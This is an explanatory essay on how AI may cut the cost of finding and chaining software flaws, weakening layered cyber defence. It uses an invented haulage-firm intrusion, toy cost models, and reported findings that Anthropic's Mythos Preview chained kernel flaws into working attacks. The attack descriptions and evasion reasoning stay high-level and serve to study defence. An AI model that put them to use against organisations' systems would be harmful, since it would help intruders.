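# How AI could weaken layered cyber defence by making attacks cheaper to find and combine

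## What layered defence is and what its layers do

Defence in depth, or layered defence, is the practice of protecting a computer system with several different safeguards, so that an attacker does not gain access to everything if one fails. Each safeguard, such as a login check or an alarm, is a layer. Organisations use several because no single layer is reliable, and because getting past all of them takes time, skill and money that most intruders would rather spend elsewhere. AI mainly affects the second reason, because it can reduce the time, skill and money an intruder needs by doing part of the work.

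### An intrusion at a small company

Marlow Freight is an invented haulage firm with two hundred staff. Clerks sign in to a web portal with a password. The portal accepts scanned delivery notes and opens them in a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps a harmful program away from the rest of the machine. An internal network boundary separates the portal from the servers that hold customer accounts and invoices. Monitoring software raises an alarm when activity is unusual, and every night the firm copies its data to storage that nobody can overwrite from the main network.

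An intruder wants to sell Marlow's customer accounts and hold its invoices to ransom. The intruder must first get past the login check. One of Marlow's clerks used the same password for an online shop, and the intruder bought a copy of the shop's customer list from thieves who had stolen it. The password works, giving the intruder a *foothold*, meaning initial access to one machine or account inside a network. The clerk's account gives access to little beyond the delivery notes.

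The program that reads those notes contains a *vulnerability*, or flaw, which is a mistake in software or its configuration that lets someone do what the system should forbid. To gain anything from a known flaw, the intruder also needs an *exploit*, a working way of using it. The exploit succeeds and gives the intruder control of one program, which is confined to a sandbox.

To get out of the sandbox, the intruder needs another flaw, in the sandbox itself. The sandbox's maker released a *patch*, a software change that removes the flaw, five weeks ago. Marlow has not installed it, and a patch protects only the systems where it is installed. If the intruder had attacked before a fix was publicly available, the flaw would have been a *zero-day*, and prompt patching would not have helped.

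The next layer is the internal boundary, which should block traffic from the portal to the account servers. An engineer opened a passage through it during a repair in the spring and forgot to close it. The intruder finds the passage after four days of searching and starts copying accounts. The copying sets off the alarm because the portal has never before read thousands of records in one night. A technician notices the alert at eight in the morning and disconnects the portal. By then the intruder has copied a tenth of the accounts and scrambled the invoice server. Marlow restores the invoices from its backups and is working normally two days later, but the backups can't undo the theft of the accounts.

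Security specialists call a series of steps like this an *attack chain*. Each step gets past or around a layer, and together they reach the attacker's goal. Marlow's first three layers failed and its alarm worked late, but its backups worked. The firm had a difficult week but is still in business, which is roughly the outcome layered defence is meant to achieve.

### From the battlefield to the network

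The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose guidance many organisations follow, defines *defense-in-depth* as a strategy that combines people, technology and operations to establish "variable barriers across multiple layers and missions of the organization". Marlow's defence, for example, relied on a technician to read the alert that the software raised.

NIST's *Engineering Trustworthy Secure Systems* (2022) advises designers to place several barriers along the path to a loss, rely on no single one, and choose barriers that differ in kind. Ideally, the early barriers prevent the loss and the later ones contain it. The difference in kind matters because two copies of the same product share the same flaws. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards, gives antivirus software as an example.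 Makers update their products at different times and concentrate on different threats, so using products from several makers at different points improves the odds that at least one catches a given piece of malicious code.

The phrase "defence in depth" comes from the army. *Defense in Depth* (Small, 2011), a critical paper written for a security certification, explains that successive lines of defence were originally meant to make an attacker spend resources and stretch supply lines until they could no longer sustain the attack, at which point the defender would counter-attack. Small quotes a US research committee as saying that the military first developed the approach to protect perimeters, and that the National Security Agency (NSA) later adopted it for mainframe computers.

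*Defensive Information Warfare*, an early American work on defending information systems, has a chapter on building a defence in depth. The armed forces were worried about their own systems. The National Academies reported that exercises such as Eligible Receiver had exposed "real and significant vulnerabilities" in military command systems. The US Department of Defense (2000) then made layering compulsory in a memorandum of 16 June, which ordered a defence-in-depth strategy across the department's networks. The strategy covered the connections between sites, the perimeter of each protected zone, the individual computers inside, and supporting services such as encryption key management.

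Small thinks that defence in depth lost something when companies adapted it from warfare to computer networks. A company cannot lawfully counter-attack, so an intruder it ejects can try again. Distance does not weaken attackers either, so one on the far side of the planet is as dangerous as one in the car park. Small concludes that layered defence, as companies practise it, leaves them more vulnerable because they exhaust themselves maintaining many costly products. The evidence for this conclusion is thin. Small lists well-known firms that suffered breaches, including Sony and RSA, but the list cannot show how many attacks the same layers stopped. The point about exhaustion looks right, though. Military defence in depth wears attackers down, while a company that cannot strike back has to hope that they tire on their own or find the attack too expensive.

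### Where the Swiss cheese model fits

People often explain layering with the Swiss cheese model, which comes from the study of accidents. The psychologist James Reason developed it in several steps over about ten years, with direct influence from John Wreathall (Larouzee, 2020, *Good and bad reasons*). Each slice of cheese stands for one defence, and the holes stand for its weaknesses. In the version that NHS Wales teaches to health workers, the holes are random in size and position. If an error gets through one slice, the next usually stops it. Harm follows only when holes in every slice line up.

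RCEMLearning's *Swiss Cheese Model*, a teaching page for emergency medicine, traces holes to latent conditions, such as understaffing or poor equipment, and active failures, which are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the patient or the system. Most incidents involve both. At Marlow, the clerk who reused a password committed an active failure. If the firm employs a single overworked technician, that is a latent condition, and it may explain the missing patch, the forgotten passage and the slow response to the alarm. Holes with a common cause line up more often than they would by chance.

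An accident gets through several layers of defence only when their holes happen to line up, but an intruder can look for holes and doesn't have to rely on luck. When a pharmacist catches a wrong prescription, that error is stopped, whereas an intruder who is blocked may study the defence and return at a better time. An intruder can also get through one layer today and wait behind it for weeks until a gap opens in the next.

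Hospitals also differ from companies in how they learn about latent failures. Hospital staff have good reason to report near misses, and those reports reveal some of the failures, but an intruder who finds a hole in a company's defences doesn't tell the company.

The Swiss cheese picture explains why one layer of defence is never enough, but it is a poor guide to how safe several layers are. It treats holes lining up as a matter of chance, while an attacker can search for holes that do. The attacker's chance of passing several layers then depends on how long the search takes and whether the attacker has the resources to finish it.

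### Four things a layer can do

A layer can prevent an attack, delay it, reveal it or limit the damage. Much of the value of layering lies in the last three, so it is a mistake to judge security products only by whether they prevent attacks, as people tend to do.

The simplest thing a layer can do is stop an attack. A layer can also delay an attack that eventually works, which helps in two ways. The delay gives defenders a chance to respond, provided someone is watching. EBSCO's encyclopedia entry *Defense in depth (computing)* puts this benefit at the centre of the whole strategy. The delay also uses up the attacker's time, and an attacker with easier targets may leave, but this benefit disappears if the extra hours matter little to the attacker.

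Detecting an attack does not stop it by itself, but according to NIST, the earlier defenders detect trouble, the more responses they can choose from, including mild ones. If Marlow's technician had seen the alert at two in the morning, suspending one clerk's account might have been enough. By eight, the only sensible response was to cut off the portal and all its users.

Limiting damage starts from the assumption that some attack will succeed. The U.S. Naval Academy's *The Asymmetry of Cybersecurity*, a page of course notes, advises designers to accept that exploitable flaws will exist and to limit how useful any one of them is to an attacker. Its first principle for doing so is least privilege, which means giving users and programs only the access they need. Marlow's clerk could open delivery notes and little else, so the stolen password gave the intruder very little direct access.

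Most products do more than one of these jobs, as Marlow's own layers show.

| Layer | Prevent | Delay | Reveal | Limit damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login check | Refuses anyone without a valid password | Slows down guessing | Records failed attempts | Ties each user to a restricted account |
| Sandbox | Blocks a hijacked program from reaching the rest of the machine | Makes the intruder find another flaw | Can log attempts to break out | Confines the harm to one program |
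| Internal boundary | Refuses traffic that no rule permits | Makes the intruder hunt for an open route | Can log refused connections | Keeps trouble in one zone out of the next |
| Alarm | Nothing, unless it also cuts connections | Nothing by itself | Flags unusual activity | Shortens the intrusion, if someone responds |
| Backups | Nothing | Nothing | Little | Restore lost data, but not its secrecy |

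Layers can also interfere with one another. NIST warns that badly coordinated controls can lock users out of a system or set off cascades of alarms. Its engineering guide also reports a subtler danger, that poorly designed lines of defence have concealed dangerous conditions from the people in charge. Suppose Marlow's portal restarts any program that crashes in the sandbox and alerts no one. Customers would not notice a fault, but neither would the technician, who might have recognised a string of odd crashes as the first sign of an intruder.

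### Why every layer has holes

The National Security Agency's *Defense in Depth*, an undated paper from the early years of the strategy, states that even the best available security products have inherent weaknesses and that an adversary will eventually find one to exploit. Some weaknesses arise because security software, like other software, is written in a hurry, but many have little to do with the product as shipped.

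Mistakes in configuration and maintenance can also leave holes, such as Marlow's forgotten passage. NIST gives the example of two organisations that use the same security mechanism, each with settings to match its own rules. If they swapped mechanisms without changing the settings, neither could be certain of the result, even though the product itself was unchanged. A firewall, the usual device for enforcing a network boundary, can be free of flaws and still let an intruder through if somebody has written the wrong rule. *Defensive Information Warfare* noted that repairs, patches and new releases all create opportunities to bypass or disable a system's defences, and that the people who do this work were often the least experienced and worst paid in their professions.

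Old software is another source of weaknesses. The telecoms company Verizon publishes a yearly study of data breaches, and its 2026 edition covers more than 22,000 breaches from November 2024 to October 2025. About 31% began with the exploitation of a vulnerability, up from 20% a year earlier, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR*. Organisations have been told about many of the flaws they leave open. The US government keeps a list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used, and Positive Technologies' *Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) reports that organisations in Verizon's survey had fully fixed only 26% of the listed flaws. The median time to patch rose by 11 days in a year, from 32 days, according to Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026*.

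CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* reports that Verizon's researchers attribute the jump from 20% to 31% more to a growing failure to keep up with patches than to AI helping attackers, though they expect new models to make matters worse.

Passwords fail differently, because a login check can work as intended and still admit the wrong person. It tests whether someone knows the password but not how they learned it. NIST's catalogue therefore includes a rule that restricts staff from using their work email addresses and passwords to open accounts on outside sites, as Marlow's clerk did. Stolen credentials, meaning login details such as passwords, were the most common way into a network in every edition of Verizon's study before 2026. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that the 2026 edition was the first in 19 years to put another method at the top.

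All these holes can be fixed, but the fixes require money or staff time, or make systems less convenient to use. A firm like Marlow could check its firewall rules every week and install each patch on the day it is released, though a patch might occasionally break the portal. Most firms do less and rely on the next layer to stop attacks that get through.

### The price of getting through

Official accounts of layered defence largely describe it as making attacks harder and more expensive. NIST reasons that having to defeat several controls raises an adversary's "work factor", the effort an attack takes, and makes detection more likely. In its paper, the NSA hopes to make successful penetrations "unaffordable". GE's *Defense in Depth*, a page of product documentation, describes layers as a way to raise "the cost and complexity of a successful attack". None of these organisations claims that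 layers will stop an attacker with unlimited patience.

Marlow's intruder needed four days to find the open passage in the internal boundary. A less patient intruder would have given up on the second day, and the firm would have concluded that its boundary worked. If the same search had taken ten minutes, that intruder would probably have found the passage too, even with the layers and their flaws (the open passage, the unpatched sandbox and the reused password) unchanged. This suggests that some of Marlow's protection came from the limits on an intruder's time rather than from the layers themselves.

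## The argument that cheap search weakens layered defence

If Marlow is safe partly because intruders have limited time, then a tool that saves them time makes Marlow less safe, even if nothing at Marlow changes. Applied to AI, this argument has five premises.

1. Every layer has flaws.
2. To reach a well-defended goal, an attacker must find flaws in several layers and join them into an attack chain.
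3. The cost of finding and joining flaws has kept most attackers away from most targets.
4. AI lowers that cost.
5. Defenders do not adjust as quickly as the cost falls.

It follows that layered defence will protect many targets less well than before, at least until defenders catch up.

The conclusion is fairly modest. Even if it is true, four layers may still be better than three, and some layers may hold however cheap search becomes. The first two premises are hard to dispute, but the third needs care because finding and joining flaws is only one of the obstacles an attacker faces. If a different obstacle was keeping attackers away, cheaper search won't bring them in.

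Attackers may not bother with a target because the search takes too long or because what they would steal is hard to sell, and AI could change one without the other. People often state the argument too strongly to allow for this. For example, the Cloud Security Alliance's *What Claude Mythos Reveals About the Future of Cybersecurity*, an article about one of Anthropic's AI models, claims that defences that relied on attackers not bothering no longer work.

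### Work factor

The idea behind the third premise is at least fifty years old. In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published eight design principles for protecting information in computers, plus two from physical security that they thought applied to computers only imperfectly. One of those two was *work factor*, a term NIST still uses. Under this principle, a designer should compare the effort needed to get around a protection with the resources of a likely attacker.

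Their example was a four-letter password, whose strength depends entirely on how fast an attacker can guess. There are 26⁴, or 456,976, possibilities. Someone who typed one every ten seconds without sleeping would need 53 days to try them all, so the password might be good enough. A computer that could test a million a second would need less than half a second.

Saltzer and Schroeder doubted that designers could often do this calculation. The number of possible passwords is known, but nobody knows how many mistakes a program contains or where they are, and they warned that it is very difficult to estimate reliably how long finding one would take. Marlow's intruder got past the sandbox and the internal boundary by finding mistakes, so Marlow could not have known in advance how much work getting past either layer would take. A firm that never had such an estimate is unlikely to notice when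 its defences become easier to get through.

### Why most people escape attack

In the traditional picture of computer security, an attacker tries everything until something works, so a defender has to block every possible attack. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, objects that this can't describe the internet. Two billion users cannot each face their own persistent attacker, because there are far fewer than two billion attackers. Even if there were two million, there would be a thousand users for every attacker.

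Herley replaces the persistent attacker with one who wants to make money. Such an attacker continues only if the average gain from an attack, counting the failures, exceeds the cost:

E{G} − C > 0

Here E{G} is the expected gain and C is the full cost, including finding suitable victims and turning access into cash. If C were zero, any target of value would be worth attacking, and defenders would again have to block everything. Herley concludes that cost is "the principal brake on attacker effort". This is a broader form of the third premise, because C covers more than the search for flaws.

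Florêncio and Herley's *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of a bank account that looks badly protected because knowing the name of the owner's dog may occasionally open it. Learning the names of a million people's dogs, however, costs far more than the information is worth. A burglar interested in one house only has to find its weakest point, but an attacker who goes after a whole population has to spend effort on every target, so many careless habits are safer than they look.

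In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Herley separates attacks by how their costs grow with the number of targets. The cost of a scalable attack, such as a mass email, hardly depends on how many people receive it. A targeted attack takes effort for each victim, so it reaches far fewer people and has to concentrate on those worth more than average. The attacker must also be able to identify them. Marlow has benefited from this, because an outsider looking at a haulage firm with two hundred staff can't tell that its customer list would be worth a week's work.

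There is some evidence that attackers behave this way. In *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, Allodi, Massacci and Williams reason from the large fixed cost of developing an exploit. They predict that mass attackers will usually exploit only one vulnerability per software version, mostly choose flaws that are easy to attack, and be slow to adopt new ones. Records of mass attacks, covering two million attack signatures, matched these predictions. So attackers leave many usable flaws alone because they already have something that works. This supports the third premise better than the low number of victims does, since people might escape attack for many reasons.

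### What language models change

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, apply this economics to large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots and coding agents. They use a simple formula:

value of an attack = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit

The formula explains why criminals concentrate on popular software. An exploit for a program with 10,000 users is cheaper to develop than one for a program with 10 million, but not a thousand times cheaper. Suppose, for illustration, that each victim brings in $1 and that the two exploits cost $50,000 and $1 million. The attack on the popular program makes $9 million, and the attack on the obscure one loses $40,000. If both exploits become a hundred times cheaper, attacking the popular program is only slightly more profitable than before,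 but attacking the obscure one now makes $9,500. The main effect of cheaper exploits is therefore on targets that were not previously worth attacking.

Carlini and colleagues describe attackers as having had to choose between crude attacks on millions of people and careful attacks on a few. They expect language models to make careful attacks on many people affordable, because a model can adapt to each victim without a person's help. In Herley's terms, some targeted attacks would become scalable.

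The argument doesn't require AI to be better than a human expert. In May 2025, Carlini and colleagues thought that models were worse than experts at finding and exploiting flaws, but still expected the economics of attacks to change. The AI doesn't have to be reliable either. If a tenth of attempts fail because the model reported a flaw that doesn't exist, the attacker loses about a tenth of the value. This holds only if failed attempts do the attacker no further harm, and one that sets off an alarm might.

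The argument applies mainly to people who attack for money. Carlini and colleagues set aside states that mount sophisticated attacks, on the grounds that such states already have all the resources they need. The cost of searching probably never protected Marlow from a government that had decided to break in.

Carlini and colleagues also describe how AI could weaken layered defence even if flaws remain just as hard to find. Defenders sensibly build layers against the attacks they see most. For example, some security software looks for programs encrypting many files, because ransomware usually does this. If AI makes it more profitable to read a victim's files and steal the valuable ones, that layer may work as designed and still miss the attack.

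### A toy model with four layers

The numbers in this model are invented. Suppose a target worth $50,000 to an attacker has four layers, and each fails one time in ten. Suppose also that the layers are independent, meaning that the failure of one makes the failure of another no more likely. The chance of getting through all four in one attempt is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001

or one in 10,000. An attacker who keeps trying will need 10,000 attempts on average. At $100 an attempt, that comes to $1 million, and no sensible thief spends $1 million to steal $50,000. At $1 an attempt, the average cost is $10,000 and the attack pays. The break-even price is $5 an attempt.

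This calculation assumes that the attacker starts over after every failure. Real intruders often don't have to. Marlow's intruder still had the clerk's password after failing to get through the internal boundary on the first day. If attackers keep their access past each layer they breach, they need an average of ten attempts per layer, or 40 in all.

| What happens after a failed attempt | Average number of attempts | Cost at $100 each | Cost at $1 each |
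|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker starts again at the first layer | 10,000 | $1,000,000 | $10,000 |
| The attacker keeps the layers already passed | 40 | $4,000 | $40 |

An attacker who keeps their progress could have attacked this target profitably at the old price. The layers were never worth $1 million to the defender, and a firm that multiplied its failure rates would have badly overestimated its safety. The fall in price still matters for smaller targets worth between $40 and $4,000.

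Whether the attacker keeps progress after a failure also affects how many layers the defender must add to restore the old level of protection. If every failure sends the attacker back to the start, two more layers of the same quality bring the average cost of a successful attack back to $1 million, even at $1 an attempt. If the attacker keeps progress, each new layer adds only ten attempts on average, and the defender would need 396 more layers to bring the cost back to $4,000. A layer that throws intruders out and makes them start again is therefore worth far more than one that only slows them down.

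The phrase "one time in ten" could also mean either that each new attempt at Marlow's sandbox has a one-in-ten chance of working, or that one firm in ten has a sandbox with a hole. On the second reading, thousands of attempts against a sound sandbox achieve nothing, and the attacker does better to try another firm. Cheap search then helps attackers find careless firms sooner but doesn't help them break into well-kept ones. Real layers are presumably a mixture of the two, so the toy model, which uses the first reading, overstates the risk to firms that look after their systems.

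### The other costs of an attack

Herley's C includes costs that the toy model leaves out. At $1 an attempt, an attacker who spends $10,000 on search has $40,000 of the $50,000 left for those other costs. If turning Marlow's data into cash costs more than that, the attack still loses money.

Getting the cash can be hard. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover fraud, so thieves need "money mules", people who accept the reversible payment and forward the money by a method that nobody can reverse. Herley reports that the supply of mules, not passwords, limits this kind of theft. Choosing victims is also difficult. If one target in 10,000 is worth attacking and the attacker needs one attack in 20 to succeed, they must find a visible feature 500 times as common among worthwhile targets as among the rest.

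AI may lower these costs as well. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* (2026), which sets out a mathematical model of attack and defence, predicts that AI will push the cost of choosing targets towards zero, although attackers will still need to check their results and maintain their equipment. Carlini and colleagues expect models to help attackers make money, for example by working out which of a victim's files matter most. But attackers still need people to act as money mules, and these costs won't necessarily fall as fast as the cost of search.

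Another objection, from Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, is that public debate uses the word "bug" for several products with very different prices. A suspected flaw is cheap, a confirmed one costs more, and a reliable attack chain against a hardened target costs far more again. In 2024 the exploit broker Crowdfense reportedly offered $5 million to $7 million for iPhone zero-days, and Pesoli and colleagues stress that such prices buy an exclusive, working capability rather than a bug.

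They write the cost of one confirmed flaw as

(cost of generating reports + cost of checking them) ÷ (number of reports × share that are genuine)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI system produces 1,000 reports at $10 each, a person spends an hour checking each one at $100 an hour, and one report in twenty is genuine. Each confirmed flaw then costs $2,200. If the AI produced the reports for free, the cost would fall only to $2,000, because nearly all the money goes on checking.

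Pesoli and colleagues built this formula for defenders, for whom confirming that a flaw is real is a heavier burden than it is for attackers. A maintainer has to read a false report, whereas an attacker can often let a machine try the flaw and discard whatever doesn't work. Even so, the objection narrows the fourth premise. AI has to reduce the effort of checking flaws and combining them, not just of finding possible ones.

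Attackers can also use known flaws, stolen passwords and deception, all of which can be cheaper than building a new exploit. Pesoli and colleagues therefore don't expect attackers to become more capable in simple proportion as finding bugs gets cheaper. If Marlow's clerks keep reusing passwords, cheaper new exploits may make little difference to how intruders first get in.

### When layers share a weakness

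The figure of one in 10,000 depends on the four layers being independent, and they almost never are. *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) applies research on critical software to this problem. Engineers had hoped that programs written by separate teams would fail independently. If so, two programs that each failed once in a thousand uses would both fail on the same use only once in a million. In experiments, the programs tended to fail on the same inputs. Pairs were still much more reliable on average than single programs, but much less reliable than they would have been if their failures were independent.

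Littlewood and Strigini argue that probability still applies when an attacker acts on purpose, because the attacker's intentions don't remove the defender's uncertainty. Marlow doesn't know who will attack, when or how, and the attacker doesn't know everything about Marlow.

For two defences, A and B, they give this equation:

P(both fail) = Q_A × Q_B + covariance

Q_A and Q_B are the average chances that each defence fails against the next attack. The covariance measures how much the two defences tend to fail against the same attacks. If they have no such tendency, the covariance is zero and the chance that both fail is Q_A times Q_B. In some of the software experiments, the covariance was far larger than that product.

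Layers that tend to miss the same attacks can protect much less than layers that fail independently. In a toy model, nine attacks in ten are routine and the tenth is unusual. Each layer lets through 5% of routine attacks and 55% of unusual ones, so it fails 10% of the time on average. Two such layers both fail 3.25% of the time, compared with 1% if their failures were independent. Four let through about one attack in 109, compared with one in 10,000.

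That still assumes that attacks arrive in a fixed mixture. An attacker can choose to send only the unusual kind, and then about one attempt in 11 gets through all four layers. At $100 an attempt, a successful attack costs about $1,100 on average, down from $1 million, even though AI hasn't lowered any prices. But the attacker has to search to find out which attacks are unusual, so cheap search and shared weaknesses make each other worse.

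Shared weaknesses can be ordinary. Breaking into thirteen servers with different passwords takes about thirteen times the effort of breaking into one, but if they all share a back door, it takes hardly more effort than a single break-in. At Marlow, an attacker with a stolen administrator's password might be able to switch off several layers at once.

Littlewood and Strigini note that two layers can still do better than independent ones if each is strong where the other is weak, which makes the covariance negative. They recommend that every layer be especially good at stopping whatever is most likely to get past the others. A second product that catches the same attacks as the first may add very little, even if it is the better of the two.

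### When the attacker can be caught

So far the attacker has been able to fail thousands of times without anyone noticing. Suppose each attempt has a 0.001 chance of success. Over 5,000 attempts that nobody observes, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99

or 99%. Now suppose each attempt also carries a 0.01 chance that the defender catches the attacker and stops the attack for good. Being caught is ten times as likely as succeeding, so the chance that success comes first is

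0.001 ÷ (0.001 + 0.01) ≈ 0.09

or 9%. A larger budget doesn't raise it. The contest ends after about 91 attempts on average, and the attacker never gets to use the thousands of others that cheap search made affordable.

Detection is the best reply to the argument that cheap search defeats layers, but it protects the defender less than it seems to. If a target is worth $50,000, a 9% chance of success is worth about $4,500 to the attacker. At $100 an attempt, 91 attempts cost $9,100, so the attacker loses money on average. At $1 an attempt, they cost $91, and the attack becomes profitable. Detection still limits the attacker's chance against any one firm, but the attacker can try the same attack on a hundred firms and expect to succeed against about nine.

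In this model, however, an attacker who loses more than $5,000 each time they are caught, for example through arrest or the loss of valuable tools, has no reason to attack even when attempts are free.

The 9% figure also depends on the attacker being shut out for good. If the attacker can return with a new address and a new stolen password, each return brings another 9% chance. Ten separate tries give a 61% chance of at least one success, and 25 give about 91%.

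Detection fails more completely when the attacker can practise elsewhere. Anyone can buy or download a copy of the sandbox that Marlow uses and make 5,000 attempts against it at home, where they can't trigger Marlow's alarm. Marlow then faces one well-rehearsed attempt. The attacker can also spread the work of rehearsing over every firm that uses the same product. The forgotten passage through Marlow's internal boundary, by contrast, existed only at Marlow, so the intruder had to search for it on Marlow's own network, and every hour of searching was a chance for someone to notice.

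AI could also make an attacker harder to catch. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) models attacker and defender as players who each decide how much to invest in AI. The attacker's investment directly raises the chance of a breach and also makes the defender's investment less effective. In the toy model, this second effect would appear as a lower chance of being caught. If that chance fell from 0.01 to 0.001 per attempt, the attacker's overall chance of success would rise from 9% to 50%.

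Defenders can layer detection as well as prevention. Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi (2026), in *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense*, simulated three detectors with made-up but plausible settings. One detector caught 62% of attacks and all three together caught 95%. When AI caught 30% of the attacks each detector would otherwise have missed, the three together caught 98%. False alarms also accumulate, which adds work for defenders. If each detector raises a false alarm 5% of the time, the three together do so about 14% of the time. The simulation also treats the detectors as independent, although Aljumaily and colleagues acknowledge that real attacks often evade related layers together.

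### Who needs to succeed only once?

A popular slogan says that attackers need to succeed only once, while defenders must succeed every time. An opposite slogan says that defenders need to catch an intruder only once. *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma* (Bejtlich, 2009) calls the first problem the defender's dilemma, since one exploited victim is enough for the intruder, and the second the intruder's dilemma, since one sign of the intrusion may be enough for the defender. Both slogans can be true because they are about different parts of an attack.

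The attacker's slogan applies to the choice between routes. In one example, *Core Collapse* gives each route to the goal three independent layers that each fail one time in ten, so any single route works 0.1% of the time. With 100 such routes, the chance that at least one works is about 9.5%. Extra routes therefore help the attacker, even though extra layers on a route help the defender. In a second example, an attack on a company's data has a one-in-a-billion chance of working through a heavily guarded route and about a one-in-2,200 chance through a developer's home computer. Strengthening the guarded route would not help, because the attacker will take the other one.

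The slogan is fully true only if one success is enough to reach the goal and failures set the attacker back very little. Marlow's intruder succeeded once, with a stolen password, and got access to some delivery notes.

The defender's slogan fits intrusions that take many steps. Magonia's *The Defenders Dilemma is a Myth*, a blog post by a security practitioner, attributes the popularity of the attacker's slogan to people who have never investigated an incident and misunderstand what a typical attack involves. If each step of an intrusion has an independent 10% chance of exposing the intruder, the chance of detection is 88% over 20 steps and 34% over four. Bejtlich notes that an intrusion becomes easier to discover as it spreads to more systems.

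But the defender must also be able to see the steps, and Bejtlich says this is often outside the security team's control because other departments own the computers. Someone must then respond before the intruder reaches the goal. Marlow's alarm did work once, in the middle of the night, but the technician did not read it until eight in the morning. The response must also remove the intruder completely.

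Easier search helps attackers choose a route because they can try more of them. It helps much less with carrying out a long series of visible steps, unless AI also makes the steps fewer or harder to detect.

### How quickly defenders adjust

The argument fails without the fifth premise, because defenders can also use AI to search for flaws. If they found and repaired every flaw before attackers could use it, cheap search would make systems safer.

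AI can find flaws for defenders too, so the case for the premise has to be that attackers can act on a discovery sooner. An attacker can use a working exploit the same day, while a company has to test a repair, approve it and install it without breaking anything. The Cloud Security Alliance estimates that attackers adapt to a new capability in days or weeks, while defenders' structural changes often take months or years. These are practitioner estimates, not measurements. Pesoli and colleagues likewise expect the bottleneck to move from finding flaws to checking reports and releasing repairs.

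Even if the premise is true now, it describes a delay that could shrink. The Alliance calls the attacker's advantage "current, not eternal", and expects AI to remove many flaws from new software before anyone installs it. It is less hopeful about old software, which many organisations can't easily repair or replace.

Defenders might also adjust by making attacks expensive again. *Make the Adversary Spend More* (2026) proposes judging decoy systems by how much they cost the attacker compared with the defender. Its decoys keep a record of each intruder, so an intruder who returns finds the same fake environment and keeps working in it. In tests with five AI models, simplifying the design cut the defender's cost per session by about 63% compared with a decoy run entirely by a language model.

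Decoys that only waste a little time won't be enough. The Alliance calculates that if one target in five is a decoy, an attacker choosing at random needs an average of 1.25 tries to hit a real one, instead of one. A 25% increase in tries does very little to offset a hundredfold fall in price. A decoy is more useful if touching it sets off an alarm, because honest users have no reason to touch it.

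## Layers that rely on attacker effort and layers that do not

Making attacks easier to find does not weaken every layer equally. Some layers protect a system only because getting past them is tedious, while others require something that extra work doesn't supply, such as a key the attacker has never seen. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) drew this distinction in April, just after the AI company Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic gave only selected partners access to the model because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws.

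Carlini and colleagues wrote that language models might force a fresh look at defences "that make exploitation tedious, rather than impossible", because models running at large scale get through tedious steps quickly. They said protections that work mainly through friction "may become considerably weaker against model-assisted adversaries", while hard barriers remain important. This prediction follows an account of attacks on Linux, the operating system on most servers, but they did not test the two kinds of protection against each other. They gave examples of each kind but did not define them.

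### What makes a barrier hard

*Friction* is protection that makes an attack slow, tedious or expensive, but not impossible. A *hard barrier* stops an attack however much ordinary effort the attacker spends, as long as the barrier's stated assumptions hold. Ordinary effort means doing more of the same, such as making more guesses, sending more messages or working more hours.

Any barrier may rest on a false assumption, and an attacker who searches for flaws is trying to find out whether it does. So, for a barrier,

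chance of getting through = chance that an assumption is false × chance that the attacker finds the weakness and can use it

Attackers can get through a friction layer even when none of its assumptions is false, so the first factor, the chance that there is a weakness to find, is 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a barrier's assumption is false at one firm in 50, and that attackers find and use such a weakness 5% of the time. They get through the barrier at one firm in 1,000. If AI raises the 5% to 90%, they get through at 18 firms in 1,000. For a friction layer, the same rise takes the number from 50 firms in 1,000 to 900.

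Both layers have become 18 times easier to pass, but the barrier still protects 98% of firms, and further searching cannot push its failures above 20 in 1,000. The formula also shows that barriers and friction differ in degree, since a barrier whose assumption is false nearly everywhere is friction.

| Protection | What it assumes | What more effort buys | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obscurity | Outsiders can't work out the design | Knowledge of the design | Someone studies or leaks it |
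| Random placement in memory | The attacker can't learn where things are | More guesses, or another flaw that reveals the location | The location leaks, or some parts never move |
| Sandbox | Its code has no usable flaw and its rules permit nothing dangerous | A better chance of finding a flaw | One flaw lets the program out |
| One-time login code | Users never give the code to an impostor | More attempts at deception, and better ones | A user types the code into a fake page |
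| Phishing-resistant login key | The key stays in its device and the site checks it correctly | Nothing, through fake pages | The attacker finds another way into the account |
| Physically separated network | Nothing crosses the gap | Nothing, from a distance | Somebody carries something across |
| Encryption | The key is secret, the mathematics is hard and the program is correct | A negligible share of the possible keys | Theft of the key, a faulty program or better mathematics |

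### Obscurity and random placement

Suppose Marlow's invoicing program is custom-built and no outsider has seen it. An intruder who gets a copy can study it for as long as they like, and whatever they learn stays useful until someone rewrites the program. Studying a program without its source code, the version that programmers read and edit, used to take rare skill. Carlini and colleagues had Mythos Preview reconstruct plausible source code from finished programs and then look for flaws. It found them in closed-source browsers and operating systems, and in the built-in software of smartphones.

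Obscurity is one of the purest examples of friction. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder advised designers against depending on it. They preferred to keep the secret in a key or password, which is easier to protect than a whole design.

Random placement relies on a small secret, which is where code sits in memory. The operating system loads programs, or its own core (the kernel), at a different place each time they start, so an intruder who can overwrite memory doesn't know what they are overwriting. If there were 500 possible positions, a blind guess would work one time in 500, and a wrong guess might crash the machine.

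Carlini and colleagues call random placement in the Linux kernel a hard barrier, but they also report nearly a dozen cases in which Mythos Preview combined two, three or four flaws into a working attack on that kernel. They explain that one flaw was often not enough because random placement means the attacker needs one flaw to reveal the location and another to do the damage. In a separate case, the kernel disclosed a location by design.

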